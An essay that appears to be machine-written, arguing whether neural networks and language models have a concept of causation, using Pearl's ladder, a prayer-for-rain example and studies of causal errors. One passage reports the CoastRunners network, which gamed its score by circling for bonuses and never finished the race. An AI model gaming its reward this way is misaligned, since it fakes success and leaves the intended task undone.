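# Can deep neural networks have a concept of causation? Which reasoning errors count against it

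## The question and the ideas it rests on

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The most familiar ones are language models, which learn from text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Many of those questions are about causes, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, what a tax would do to a price, or whether a patient would have lived without the operation. Language models get many of these right and some wrong. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether any deep neural network has a concept of causation, meaning the capacity to think of one thing as bringing about another.

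Sceptics often argue from mistakes. A network that fails an easy problem, or solves one and then fails a trivial variation on it, seems to be matching patterns without understanding the problem. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of these debates, describes a common reply that people fail in similar ways and everyone still counts them as able to reason. The reply also applies to causal reasoning, where people make systematic mistakes too.

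To resolve the conflict between the argument and the reply, we need to hold that only some causal mistakes show that a network lacks the concept of causation, and then say which. If any causal mistake were enough, human mistakes would show that people lack the concept too, which hardly anybody believes. If no mistake could ever be enough, however gross or often repeated, then saying that a network has the concept would rule nothing out, and one could say the same of a thermostat. A tolerable error is a mistake in causal reasoning that is compatible with having the concept. A disqualifying error is a mistake, or a pattern of mistakes, that shows the concept is absent.

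The puzzle rests on the premise that people have the concept of causation, and there is good evidence for it. Gopnik (2024), in *Causal Learning*, reviews two decades of experiments with young children. By age four, children can use statistics and the results of actions to work out what causes what in physical, biological and psychological cases, and they can infer unseen causes. They also run small experiments in play. These abilities don't make them reliable causal reasoners, but it is hard to describe what they do without saying that they think about causes.

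### Causal facts, causal reasoning and the concept

Discussions of the subject often conflate knowing causal facts, reasoning well about causes, and having the concept of causation, though these can occur separately.

Having the concept of causation does not depend on how many causal facts something contains. A printed encyclopedia contains thousands and has no concepts at all, while a four-year-old knows rather few and has the concept. False beliefs about causes do not show that the concept is missing either. A physician who believed that bad air causes malaria was wrong, but she could only make that mistake because she thought of the air as bringing about the disease.

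Having a concept of causation is also different from reasoning well about causes. Many adults make mistakes on probability problems with two possible causes, but we would naturally say that they reasoned badly about causes, which assumes that they were reasoning about causes. Conversely, a few lines of code can correctly compute every figure in the worked example below, yet few people would say that the code thinks about rain. So a score on causal problems, whether high or low, does not by itself settle whether a system has the concept. How much reasoning ability the concept requires depends on what it takes to have any concept, and philosophers disagree about that.

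### How networks and language models learn

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. When the network receives an input, each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights on their connections, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with the desired one, measures the difference as a single number (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss slightly. After millions or billions of repetitions, the network does the task well. Engineers choose the layout, the examples and the loss, but they do not write in a rule about causes, and they cannot tell just by looking at the finished weights whether training has produced one.

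Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the network receives text and code, often trillions of words, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to assign a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", it should put most of its probability on "be". The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not dependably follow instructions. In posttraining, engineers train it further on sample conversations, and then on human rankings of its answers, so that it favours answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models go through another stage, in which they learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. This raises scores on reasoning problems. The written steps are weaker evidence about the reasoning itself, since Millière and Buckner cite studies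 in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right.

The objective used to pretrain a language model doesn't fully describe what the model does, because the network may pick up other abilities as it learns to predict text well. Later stages also train it for other purposes. Concluding from pretraining that a language model only predicts words, and therefore has no concepts, is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. But the network may not have picked up a concept of causation, so we need evidence from the trained network to tell whether it has one.

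Such evidence is hard to interpret because competence, an underlying ability, can differ from performance, which is how well the ability shows in behaviour under particular conditions. A fluent English speaker who is exhausted may produce a garbled sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Similarly, a language model can have the competence and still fail because a test makes some further demand unrelated to the ability in question. It can also succeed without the competence, because the test questions or close relatives of them were in its training text, or because some superficial feature of the questions happens to go with the right answer. The distinction is necessary here but easy to abuse, since anyone can defend a claim of competence by blaming each failure on the conditions, which makes the claim empty. Such an explanation carries weight only if it predicts something, for instance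 that the failures will go away once the conditions improve.

### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation is the standard way of separating causal questions from merely statistical ones. It ranks questions into three levels. Questions of association are about how likely Y is given that we observe X, written P(Y | X). Questions of intervention are about how likely Y is if someone sets X from outside, written P(Y | do(X)). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened had X been different, given what did happen.

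One historical case shows how far the answers can differ. For centuries the Catholic church in Murcia, a city in the dry south of Spain, prayed for rain during droughts. *Praying for Rain* (Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan, 2023) matched the church's records for 1600 to 1836 with notable rainfalls in the town council's minutes. After adjustment for the time of year, the chance of notable rain on a given day was 71% higher if the church had prayed in the previous month (0.144 percentage points more, on a daily average of 0.203%). The prayers did not cause the rain. In Murcia the chance of rain falls for about two months after the last rainfall and then rises, roughly doubling in a long dry spell, which is when the church prayed.

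Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, uses the case to explain Pearl's ladder and draws it as a causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

Prayer ← Drought → Rain

This example follows the ladder step by step, using invented numbers that are simpler than the real ones. The probability of drought is 0.3. The church prays with probability 0.9 in a drought and 0.1 otherwise. Rain follows with probability 0.6 after a drought and 0.2 otherwise.

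In terms of association, prayer is a good sign of rain. The church prays with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and 0.27 of that 0.34 falls in droughts. An observer who sees the church praying should put the probability of drought at 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79, and the probability of rain at 0.79 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.2, or about 0.52. If the church is not praying, the probability of drought drops to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05, and the probability of rain drops to about 0.22.

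Now suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether the church prays. Prayer no longer depends on drought, so the intervention deletes the arrow from drought to prayer in the graph and leaves everything else unchanged. Drought still has a probability of 0.3 whichever way the coin lands. The probability of rain is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32 whether or not the church prays, so praying does not make rain more likely.

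Questions at the counterfactual level take into account what actually happened. For example, given that the church prayed and it rained, would it have rained without the prayer? On this graph, it certainly would have, because prayer played no part in causing the rain.

| Level | Question | Expression | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The church is praying. How likely is rain? | P(rain \| prayer) | about 0.52 |
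| Association | The church is not praying. How likely is rain? | P(rain \| no prayer) | about 0.22 |
| Intervention | Someone makes the church pray. How likely is rain? | P(rain \| do(prayer)) | 0.32 |
| Intervention | Someone keeps the church from praying. How likely is rain? | P(rain \| do(no prayer)) | 0.32 |
| Counterfactual | It prayed and it rained. How likely is rain had it not prayed? | P(rain had there been no prayer \| prayer, rain) | 1 |

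Each step up the ladder requires more information than the step below. A different world, whose graph is Prayer → Rain, could have exactly the same frequencies of prayer and rain. In that world, making the church pray would raise the probability of rain from 0.22 to 0.52. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart using a table that records only prayers and rainfalls, and Pearl's argument that networks trained on observations cannot learn about causes starts from this fact.

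Even a correct causal graph with correct probabilities may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6 after a drought and 0.2 without one. There was a drought, then it rained, and someone asks whether it would have rained without the drought. The probability that it would have could be anything from zero to one third, because the two figures don't determine how many of the days on which it would rain without a drought are also days on which it would rain after one.

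The ladder classifies questions rather than a thinker's concepts, but it gives the discussion something definite to test. It rests on the interventionist definition of causation, which Gopnik sets out: X is causally related to Y if and only if an intervention that changes X would change Y. Nicotine-stained fingers are a sign of lung cancer, but washing them doesn't prevent it. Someone who could never see the difference between these two observations probably wouldn't have the concept of causation.

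### Three mistakes

Three mistakes will serve as test cases. Each is easy to describe, and each has figured in research on language models.

The first error is giving too little weight to an alternative cause. If a car will not start, the cause could be a flat battery or an empty tank. A driver who finds that the tank is empty should then suspect the battery less than before, because the empty tank already explains the failure. Psychologists call this drop in suspicion explaining away, and they call the underlying structure, two independent causes with one shared effect, a collider. People typically lower their suspicion too little. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave collider problems to more than twenty language models and compared their answers with those of 48 undergraduates from an earlier experiment. Most of the models showed stronger explaining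 away than the students. If this error were enough to rule out a concept of causation, it would therefore rule one out for the students before it did for most of the models.

Another mistake is to infer from a correlation that changing one variable would change the other. A citizen of the imaginary Murcia makes this mistake if he notices that rain is more than twice as likely when the church prays and concludes that the church should pray for rain. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues model how even a sensible person could keep such a belief. People judge the chance of rain without prayer from the times when the church isn't praying, and the chance is low during most of those times. Once the church starts praying, it continues until rain falls, so nobody sees what would have happened in a long drought without prayer.

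Psychologists call this the illusion of causality, and *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* mentions proposals that trace superstition, prejudice and misinformation to it. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) tested language models for the illusion. It collected 100 abstracts of observational studies that reported spurious correlations, had three models write news headlines for them, and checked whether the headlines presented the correlations as causal. Headlines are an awkward test of the illusion, because headline writers exaggerate to attract readers and may know they are doing so.

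A single instance of this mistake doesn't show whether the person or system making it has the concept of causation. The citizen of Murcia believes that prayer brings rain. His belief is false, but it is about causation, so he must have the concept to hold it. Now take a system that has learned only the association between prayer and rain. Asked what will happen if the church is made to pray, it answers 0.52, the same answer it gives to the question about observing prayer. The citizen might give that answer too, but his would express a mistaken causal thought, while the system's might not express any causal thought.

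The remaining mistake is changing a causal answer when only the names of the variables change. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) took questions from CLadder, a collection of roughly 10,000 yes-or-no problems covering Pearl's three levels, and replaced the meaningful names with placeholders. "Smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, while the causal graph, the probabilities and the correct answer stayed the same. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, where guessing would give about 50%. Average accuracy did not drop on questions about association, but the models were already close to guessing on those. In the main tests, the models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any working, which would make a probability problem hard for anyone.

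But when Dettki and colleagues made a similar change, replacing the names with random ten-character strings, Gemini-2.5-pro's judgments hardly shifted, while smaller and older models were markedly more sensitive. Content affects people's reasoning too. In logic problems, they accept an invalid argument more readily when they find its conclusion believable. It is harder to say whether meaningless strings would change their answers to collider problems, because Dettki and colleagues had no human answers for that version.

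## The view that networks trained on observations cannot have the concept

Some philosophers and computer scientists think a network cannot have the concept of causation. They hold that a language model would lack it even if it answered every causal question correctly, because of either its training data or the kind of thing it is. If they are right, there is no point in asking which of its errors show that it lacks the concept.

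### Pearl's argument from learning

Judea Pearl, who devised the ladder of causation, gave the most influential argument of this kind. It doesn't depend on the details of a network's design, only on what any learner could find out from the data it receives. As Tiehen presents it, it goes roughly like this:

1. The associations among a set of variables do not settle which of them cause which.
2. Standard deep neural networks learn only associations from their training data.
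3. A system that has only associations to go on needs some causal assumptions, which it did not learn from those data, to reach any causal conclusion.
4. Nobody gives standard networks such assumptions.
5. Therefore, standard networks cannot learn or understand causal relations.

Pearl sometimes sums up the need for assumptions with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". He applies it to people as well as machines, and thinks people can learn about causes because they start life with a causal template. He also thinks programmers could write a causal model into a machine, so his view allows that computers could reason about causes.

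The case of Murcia illustrates the first premise, since the same frequencies of prayer and rain could arise whether drought leads to both or prayer brings rain. Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard (2022) proved the general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. It shows that, for causal models in general, even complete knowledge of one level of the ladder leaves questions open at the levels above it. Without further assumptions, we therefore cannot work out what interventions would do, even from unlimited and error-free observations.

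The theorem applies only to a learner with no causal assumptions, and the assumptions that would help can be quite general. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) mentions an algorithm that assumes that effects are proportional to their causes and that the random variation does not follow a bell curve. From only paired measurements of altitude and temperature in different places, it can infer that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. The algorithm's assumptions are still causal, but they include no facts about mountains or weather. Tiehen notes that some researchers have tried to build such general assumptions into deep learning models, although the familiar language models do not have them.

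A more serious problem is that Pearl's conclusion conflates learning causal relations with understanding them. Someone who has seen only the frequencies of prayer and rain cannot know whether prayer brings rain. But she can understand the suggestion that it does, as well as the rival suggestion about drought, and say what experiment would decide between them. She needs the concept of causation even to be unsure which is true. So the theorem's limit on what the data determine does not limit which concepts a learner has.

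Pearl's supporters could answer that if a causal model and a table of frequencies predict the training data equally well, training that rewards only prediction does not favor the causal model. This is a good answer for a network trained only on counts of prayers and rainfalls. Whether it works for language models depends on what is in their training data.

### What Pearl conceded about text

Language models learn from text, and people often write about causes. They publish the results of drug trials, explain how to fix a car, and argue in court about what would have happened if the driver had braked. So a model trained on text observes only words, but many of them describe interventions and counterfactuals.

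Pearl has accepted this point. He and Mackenzie had written that machine learning was stuck on the ladder's lowest level. Five years later, Mackenzie interviewed him for *Amstat News* (*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, 2023). Pearl said he had been forced to reconsider his proof because he had overlooked the possibility that the training text would itself contain causal information. He said the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

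Pearl had tried ChatGPT on his own firing squad problem, in which two soldiers fire when their captain signals and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had not fired. ChatGPT began with a warning that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead because the other soldier would have fired, and Pearl graded this answer A+.

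But Pearl said that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own into which it could fit new knowledge. You would have to prompt it from scratch, he said, for a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculations, because "It won't generalize." He also said that a network trained on data from real firing squads instead of text could not even understand the question. *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, a blogger's summary of another conversation, attributes a similar distinction to him, between learning from the causal models that people put into text and learning causality from data alone.

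So Pearl's argument still holds for networks trained on bare measurements, such as Murcia's rainfall records. For language models, Pearl has replaced his claim of impossibility with a claim about what ChatGPT had failed to learn by 2023. If the problem is that a model cannot carry a causal structure from one story to another, we can test for it, and the model's errors become relevant again. Some evidence goes against Pearl's claim as applied to newer models, since Gemini-2.5-pro gave nearly the same judgments on collider problems when Dettki and colleagues replaced the names with random strings.

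Tiehen's 2026 paper, which starts from Pearl's argument, cites the *Amstat News* interview as evidence that Pearl extends the limit to language models. In that interview, Pearl denied that ChatGPT has a causal model, but he also gave up the claim that a system trained on observations cannot get answers about interventions and counterfactuals from those observations.

### Explaining success without the concept

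Tiehen has another argument, which Pearl's concession does not undermine. In an earlier poster, *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, he considered Pearl's proposed test of whether a machine, given a simple story, can answer causal questions as well as a three-year-old. Pearl had argued that deep learning systems would never be able to answer questions about interventions. Tiehen expected language models to pass the test eventually, and concluded that the test was bad.

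His reason was that a language model can read the word "cause" as easily as the word "red", even though causal relations are unobservable. It can therefore learn how likely certain causal and counterfactual sentences are to follow a description of a firing squad. This likelihood is a conditional probability, which belongs to the lowest level of the ladder. By learning enough such probabilities, the model could answer Pearl's questions without inferring a cause.

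In the 2026 paper, Tiehen applies the same idea to words for mental states. A child who sees Joanna crying has to infer that she is in pain, whereas a language model trained on the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain" is given the word "pain" along with "crying". Tiehen thinks that we understand pain and belief through a theory of what causes them and what they cause, so he infers that a model without the concept of causation has no concept of pain or belief either. He accepts that a similar argument would rule out an understanding of everyday physics. These conclusions all depend on whether his explanation of the models' success is right.

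This argument shows that correct answers are not enough to prove that a model has the concept, but it does not show that the concept is missing. Every language model outputs probabilities for the next word, and so would one that worked out a causal graph along the way. Nor can a model simply look up how often each answer follows a story that nobody has told before. It has to generalise from other stories, and the disagreement is about what it learned that lets it do so. Describing its output as conditional probabilities does not settle what it learned, and treating that description as a full explanation would commit the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn about.

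*Causal Parrots* gives a more precise version of the idea that language models succeed by repeating what they have read. Countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person, presumably because wealth increases both. Suppose an encyclopedia says that wealth causes both and that chocolate has no effect on prizes. A reader who also knows that a quarter of countries have many laureates can work out that making a country eat chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter. Zečević and colleagues call the model of a text about causes "meta" because observing the text is enough to answer questions about interventions on the world it describes. They see this as a loophole in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

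Zečević and colleagues then conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the relevant causal fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimised its training error. To prove this, they would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the text and show that those facts were the best answers by the standard of the training objective. They consider both infeasible or at least extremely difficult, so they only tested how well language models answer causal questions.

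One of their tests had 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, Aleph Alpha's Luminous 50%, and Meta's OPT 20%. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-3 reached 100%. Luminous and OPT improved too, but in some of these runs they gave the same answer to every question, and always answering yes was enough to score 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right without examples, although Zečević and colleagues suspect that the questions were in its training data, because they had published an earlier version.

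These failures by older models are weak support for the parrot hypothesis, because a system that is bad at causal chains may still be doing more than reciting when it succeeds. A variation in which Zečević and colleagues used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong" for the causes and effects is better evidence. GPT-4 answered all six of these questions correctly, and it could not have remembered from an encyclopedia what a Quab causes. If it had read many arguments of the same form and applied the form to new words, it did what a student does when she applies a rule learned in class to new cases, and we would not call her a parrot. However, the test is small, and it is little evidence about causation in particular, since "is taller than" follows the same rule about chains as "causes" does in these questions.

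Zečević and colleagues also suggest that learning from physical measurements is what we mean by understanding, and that someone who merely reads the Wikipedia article on altitude and temperature lacks it. This can't be right as a general rule, because we learn most causal facts by being told them. Few people have measured how temperature changes with altitude, and few who know that smoking causes lung cancer have studied smokers. Zečević and colleagues themselves remark that people, like language models, usually recall that higher places are colder without consulting any data. In his interview, Pearl likewise compared language models to pupils whose teachers learned everything from books and cannot experiment.

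For Pearl, the difference is that a human pupil already has a causal template and uses testimony to fill it in. Being told that mosquitoes spread malaria helps someone who already understands what it is for one thing to cause another. It's less clear that testimony could give her that understanding if she had none. So the comparison with testimony refutes the claim that learning from text rules out the concept of causation, but it doesn't explain how a language model could acquire the concept.

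### Learning by difference-making

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) tries to explain how training on text could teach a network causal structure. He starts with how people find out which switch controls a light in an unfamiliar room. They flip one switch and leave the others alone. If the light changes, the switch makes a difference to it, and if it doesn't, the switch is irrelevant. The inference works only if nothing else relevant changes at the same time, a requirement Pietsch calls homogeneity. Philosophers call this procedure the method of difference, and controlled experiments rely on it.

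Pietsch argues that training on sufficiently varied text has much the same effect as flipping switches, even though language models don't flip any. He imagines a training text with four short sentences about translation, each ending with the translated word. The first gives "Hund" as the German for the English word "dog". The second is identical except that it calls "dog" a token instead of a word. The third gives the French, "chien", and the fourth gives "Katze" as the German for "cat".

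Suppose the network has to predict the last word of each sentence. If it ignores the change from "German" to "French", or from "dog" to "cat", it will get at least one sentence wrong and its loss will be larger. Its loss will also be larger if it treats the change from "word" to "token" as important. Training reduces the loss, so it should gradually favour a network that responds to the words that make a difference and ignores the others.

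Pietsch thinks this also protects a network against spurious correlations. Suppose that rain always makes the street wet, while the street is wet 95% of the time when people are wearing raincoats. A network that relies even slightly on raincoats will make mistakes that it would avoid by relying on rain alone. Training should therefore lead it to ignore raincoats.

The example works because the data include the rain. If the text mentioned only raincoats and streets, a network would predict best by relying on the raincoats. The same happens in Murcia's records, where nobody wrote down the drought as such, so the best prediction of rain depends on prayer even though prayer doesn't affect the rain. Pietsch's homogeneity requirement rules out such cases, but the text alone doesn't show whether the requirement holds.

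His own mathematics makes the same point. Suppose that a certain word follows a given passage in a fraction *y* of *N* training examples, and the network gives it probability *x*. The total loss is

−*N*[*y* ln *x* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *x*)]

and it is smallest when *x* = *y*. If the word follows 30% of the time, the network does best to give it a probability of 0.3. What training rewards, then, is matching the conditional frequencies of words, as Pearl's argument assumes. Pietsch gives a good reason to think that these frequencies carry a lot of causal information when the text is varied. He does not show that training goes beyond association.

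The method also doesn't identify the direction of causation. In "The street is wet because it has just rained", the word "wet" makes "rained" more likely, but wet streets do not cause rain. Words for effects help to predict words for causes just as well as the other way round, so a network would need to learn something more to know which is which. The method doesn't distinguish causes from definitions either. "Dog" makes a difference to "Hund" because of what the words mean, not because one causes the other. Pietsch regards this as a virtue in an account of language, where it's often hard to say whether a sentence states a fact or a definition, but it is a drawback in an account of the concept of causation. His paper is also a philosophical argument without experiments, so it can make causal learning from text plausible but cannot establish whether any particular network has done it.

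### Actions, agents and tools

Language models learn from text, but later stages of training also reward them for some of their own answers. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Since the results depend on what the system does, the data are about interventions as well as observations.

When Mackenzie asked whether reinforcement learning gets a machine to the second level of the ladder, Pearl put it at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But Pearl said it could infer nothing about a third move it had never tried, or about the effect of combining two actions it had tried separately. That would be true of a program that stored a separate score for each move. A network that generalises across positions might do better, and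 experiments can test how well it does. A language model's actions are also quite limited, since in ordinary conversation it only produces text. Rewards can teach it that one answer pleases people more than another without teaching it anything about what causes rain. Later experiments on passive learning, where a network observes without acting, bear on how much acting matters.

Others think that having the concept depends entirely on acting. Yildirim and Paul (2024) had proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning success at predicting text in particular tasks, and that this might grow into the kind of knowledge of the world that people have. They suggested that, to do a task well, a model may infer its structure, which may reflect causes and processes in the real world. They admitted that this last step takes a leap of faith.

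Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that a language model is a tool and knows nothing, just as a map does not know the way home. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use the tool. Language models, they say, have no tasks of their own and only perform ours. Psychologists also use "instrumental knowledge" to mean what people and animals learn about the results of their own actions. To illustrate the difference, they imagine someone who sees coloured lights on a wall in a repeating sequence of green, yellow and red. She can soon predict the next colour, but she may have no idea that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it.

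If Goddu and colleagues are right, it makes no sense to look for an error that would disqualify a language model from having the concept of causation. The model would have no view about causes, so a wrong causal answer would not be a mistake on its part, just as a bad map can mislead its user without having made a mistake about where the river is.

But the comparison with maps doesn't show that language models lack knowledge. A guide dog does a job that people gave it and may still know the way home, so serving people's purposes doesn't rule out knowledge. Maps lack knowledge for other reasons. They don't respond to questions, and they can't use one piece of information to work out another, whereas language models do both. Anyone who relies on the comparison needs a further argument that these differences don't matter.

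The traffic-light example is more convincing, because it shows that someone can predict something without understanding what produces it. But the sequence on the wall is so simple that she gains nothing by thinking about its cause. Predicting what people will write about traffic lights, including power cuts, repairs and accidents, is a very different problem. Goddu and colleagues would reply that no amount of prediction can produce the notion of making something happen. They support this with evidence that children's concept of a cause develops from their experience of goal-directed actions. But those actions include other people's as well as the child's own, and a child learns about other people's actions by watching. Even if humans acquire the concept by acting, there might be another way to acquire it.

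Pearl doesn't think acting is enough either. According to Tiehen, Pearl and Mackenzie suggest that most animals remain at the level of association, even though they have bodies and pursue goals. Goddu and colleagues agree with Pearl that language models lack the concept, but they think the models would need to be agents to have it, whereas Pearl thinks they would need a causal model.

Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, takes a more radical view. He argues that it is a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is, to think that a computation understands anything at all. Pearl wants to add causal reasoning to machine learning, but Bishop thinks the improved machine would understand causes no better than the old one, since it would still only compute. His position does not depend on the training data, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem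 or anything special about causation, and it applies equally to the concepts of a dog or a chair. No causal test could count for or against it, because on his view a network that answered every question correctly would lack understanding just as much as one that failed them all.

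## The view that errors humans also make cannot disqualify a network

If Bishop were right, a network's causal mistakes would tell us nothing. Defenders of networks usually accept that mistakes matter but ask critics to judge networks and people by the same standard. Written out, this is the parity argument:

1. People have the concept of causation.
2. People make error E.
3. So making E is compatible with having the concept.
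4. So the fact that a network makes E does not, by itself, show that it lacks the concept.

The undergraduates in Dettki and colleagues' comparison gave too little weight to an alternative cause. On this view, a network that makes the same error could still have a concept of causation.

The argument that human errors cannot disqualify a network works for one error at a time. People make many different causal errors, but it doesn't follow that anyone makes all of them, and a network that did might well lack the concept of causation. The argument therefore extends to a combination of errors only if individual people show the same combination.

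Even a single error that is compatible with having the concept can be evidence against having it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thinkers who have the concept make a certain error half the time, and systems without it make the error 90% of the time. Someone who initially gives a network a 50% chance of having the concept should lower that to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, after seeing the error once. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a student has the concept should still be 99.8% sure after seeing the same error. So we can react differently to the same mistake without being biased, because we know so much more about the student.

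### Machines compared with an idealised person

Some critics do seem biased, though, because they overestimate how well people do. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which combines the assumption that only the human way of doing something counts with an exaggerated idea of how well humans do it. Buckner first described the bias in comparisons between people and other animals. In some of these, the human subjects sat on a familiar caregiver's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas.

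One of his examples is a network that OpenAI researchers trained to play a boat-racing game, *CoastRunners*, by rewarding it for its score. The network steered the boat in tight circles away from the course, collecting bonus items that kept reappearing, and never finished the race. Critics take behaviour like this to show that a network has found a trick without understanding the problem.

Buckner compares the boat to people playing *Fallout 4*. Building and dismantling a statue in that game earns a few experience points, so some players built and dismantled tens of thousands of statues, for twelve hours straight. We conclude that the game is badly designed and that the players were clever to notice, not that they misunderstood what they were doing. Buckner thinks we should be equally ready to blame the design of the reward when a network does something similar.

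The comparison shows that chasing a badly chosen reward isn't proof of misunderstanding. But we have other reasons to think the players understand the game. They could explain what it is about, admit that the statues are silly, and play normally if the designers removed the loophole. The circling boat gives us no reason to think the network understands the game. So the example weakens an argument against networks without providing one in their favour. Buckner would accept this, since he says he isn't trying to show that networks are deeply similar to human minds.

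He also leaves open whether networks can distinguish causes from correlations, though he remarks that many people confuse the two and expects comparative bias to affect that debate as well. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how researchers studying grammar might show this bias by demanding near-perfect accuracy from a network while ignoring people's slips. A similarly biased test of causal reasoning would require the right probability on every collider problem, a standard the undergraduates would also fail to meet.

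### Matching the conditions

Even a critic who judges human performance accurately can compare it unfairly with a machine's. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on research in which psychologists showed infants a puppet show. The infants stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They apparently expected things to fall, although babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that this would happen. They may drop them only because they can't control their hands well.

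Firestone recommends three ways of making comparisons with machines equally fair: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. He and a colleague, Zhou, tried giving people a machine's limitations. Image-recognition networks make seemingly bizarre mistakes, such as confidently labeling certain patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle. The networks have to pick from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that the picture shows nothing in particular. When people also had to choose from a short list, they tended to pick the network's label more often than chance.

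Networks sometimes do worse than people even when the test conditions are matched. Firestone describes an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All nine performed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and blurry vision could not explain why people did better. Firestone concludes that this failure, unlike the one in the crossword puzzle example, reflects a real difference in ability.

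His examples are about vision, but the same approach applies to causal problems, where at least four conditions matter.

A person solving a collider problem in her head has to remember several probabilities while combining them, whereas a language model can refer back to the full text of the problem throughout. Giving the person pencil and paper removes much of this difference in memory.

Differences in thinking time can also put the model at a disadvantage. A person can think for a minute before answering, but the small models that Yu and Zhou tested had to answer at once. A fair test would either let the models write out their working or make people answer in a few seconds.

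Solvers can also interpret the same instructions differently. One might take "How likely is it that the battery is flat?" as a request for an impression, and another as a request for an exact calculation. The required format can also cause errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model may be unable to answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format, yet the probabilities it assigns to different continuations may show that it can handle the question.

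Background knowledge is the hardest condition to match, because people bring assumptions to a problem that its author never mentioned. Suppose a car's battery is flat 10% of the time and its tank is empty 10% of the time, independently, and either one stops the car from starting. When the car won't start, the probability of a flat battery is 0.10 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, that probability should drop back to 0.10.

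Now suppose she assumes that careless owners tend to neglect both, so that 40% of cars with an empty tank also have a flat battery. The probability of a flat battery starts at 0.10 / 0.16, or about 0.63, and drops only to 0.40 when she learns the tank is empty. An experimenter who intended the two causes to be independent would say she hadn't lowered her suspicion enough, although she reasoned correctly from what she believed.

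### What a shared error leaves open

A network might also answer 0.40 without making any such assumption. It could have learned from text by people who give too little weight to alternative causes, or it could tend to produce numbers near the middle of the scale. Although the answers match, only the driver's is evidence that she was thinking about what stopped the car.

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) explain why it is a fallacy to infer a matching mechanism from matching behaviour. If a network worked as people do, its behaviour would resemble ours, but the converse doesn't follow, because very different mechanisms can produce the same answers. They also complain of a double standard in neuroscience that favours networks. Researchers treat a match with human data as evidence that a network works like a brain, but tend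 to respond to a mismatch by saying the network needs more adjustment.

In a 2023 paper, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues called for severe tests of such claims. The idea comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who discusses their paper in a blog post, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. If a test had practically no chance of exposing a claim as false, passing it is poor evidence for the claim. Mayo describes an experiment in which people and networks learned to classify objects made of several parts. The category depended on how the parts were arranged, and at first the networks seemed to do as well as people. The experimenters then rearranged the parts, for example by moving the top part to the bottom. People put the new object in a different category, but the networks did not.

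A network that makes the same mistakes as people may still differ from them in other ways. Millière and Buckner describe a network by Lake and Baroni that learned to follow instructions in small invented languages. It was as accurate as people and reproduced their characteristic errors. Critics then found that it failed on trivial variations of what it had learned and could not handle more repetitions than its training included.

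A severe test of whether people and a network make a causal mistake for the same reason would change something that should affect the mistake. Suppose people who learn that the tank is empty lower their suspicion of the battery too little because they doubt that the two causes are independent. An experimenter could tell them that one coin toss decided whether to drain the battery and another decided whether to empty the tank. If their doubt explains the mistake, the mistake should shrink. A network that merely reproduced the numbers people usually give might not change its answers. If people and the network both changed their answers in the same way, that would be much better evidence that they make the mistake for the same reason than a match between their original answers.

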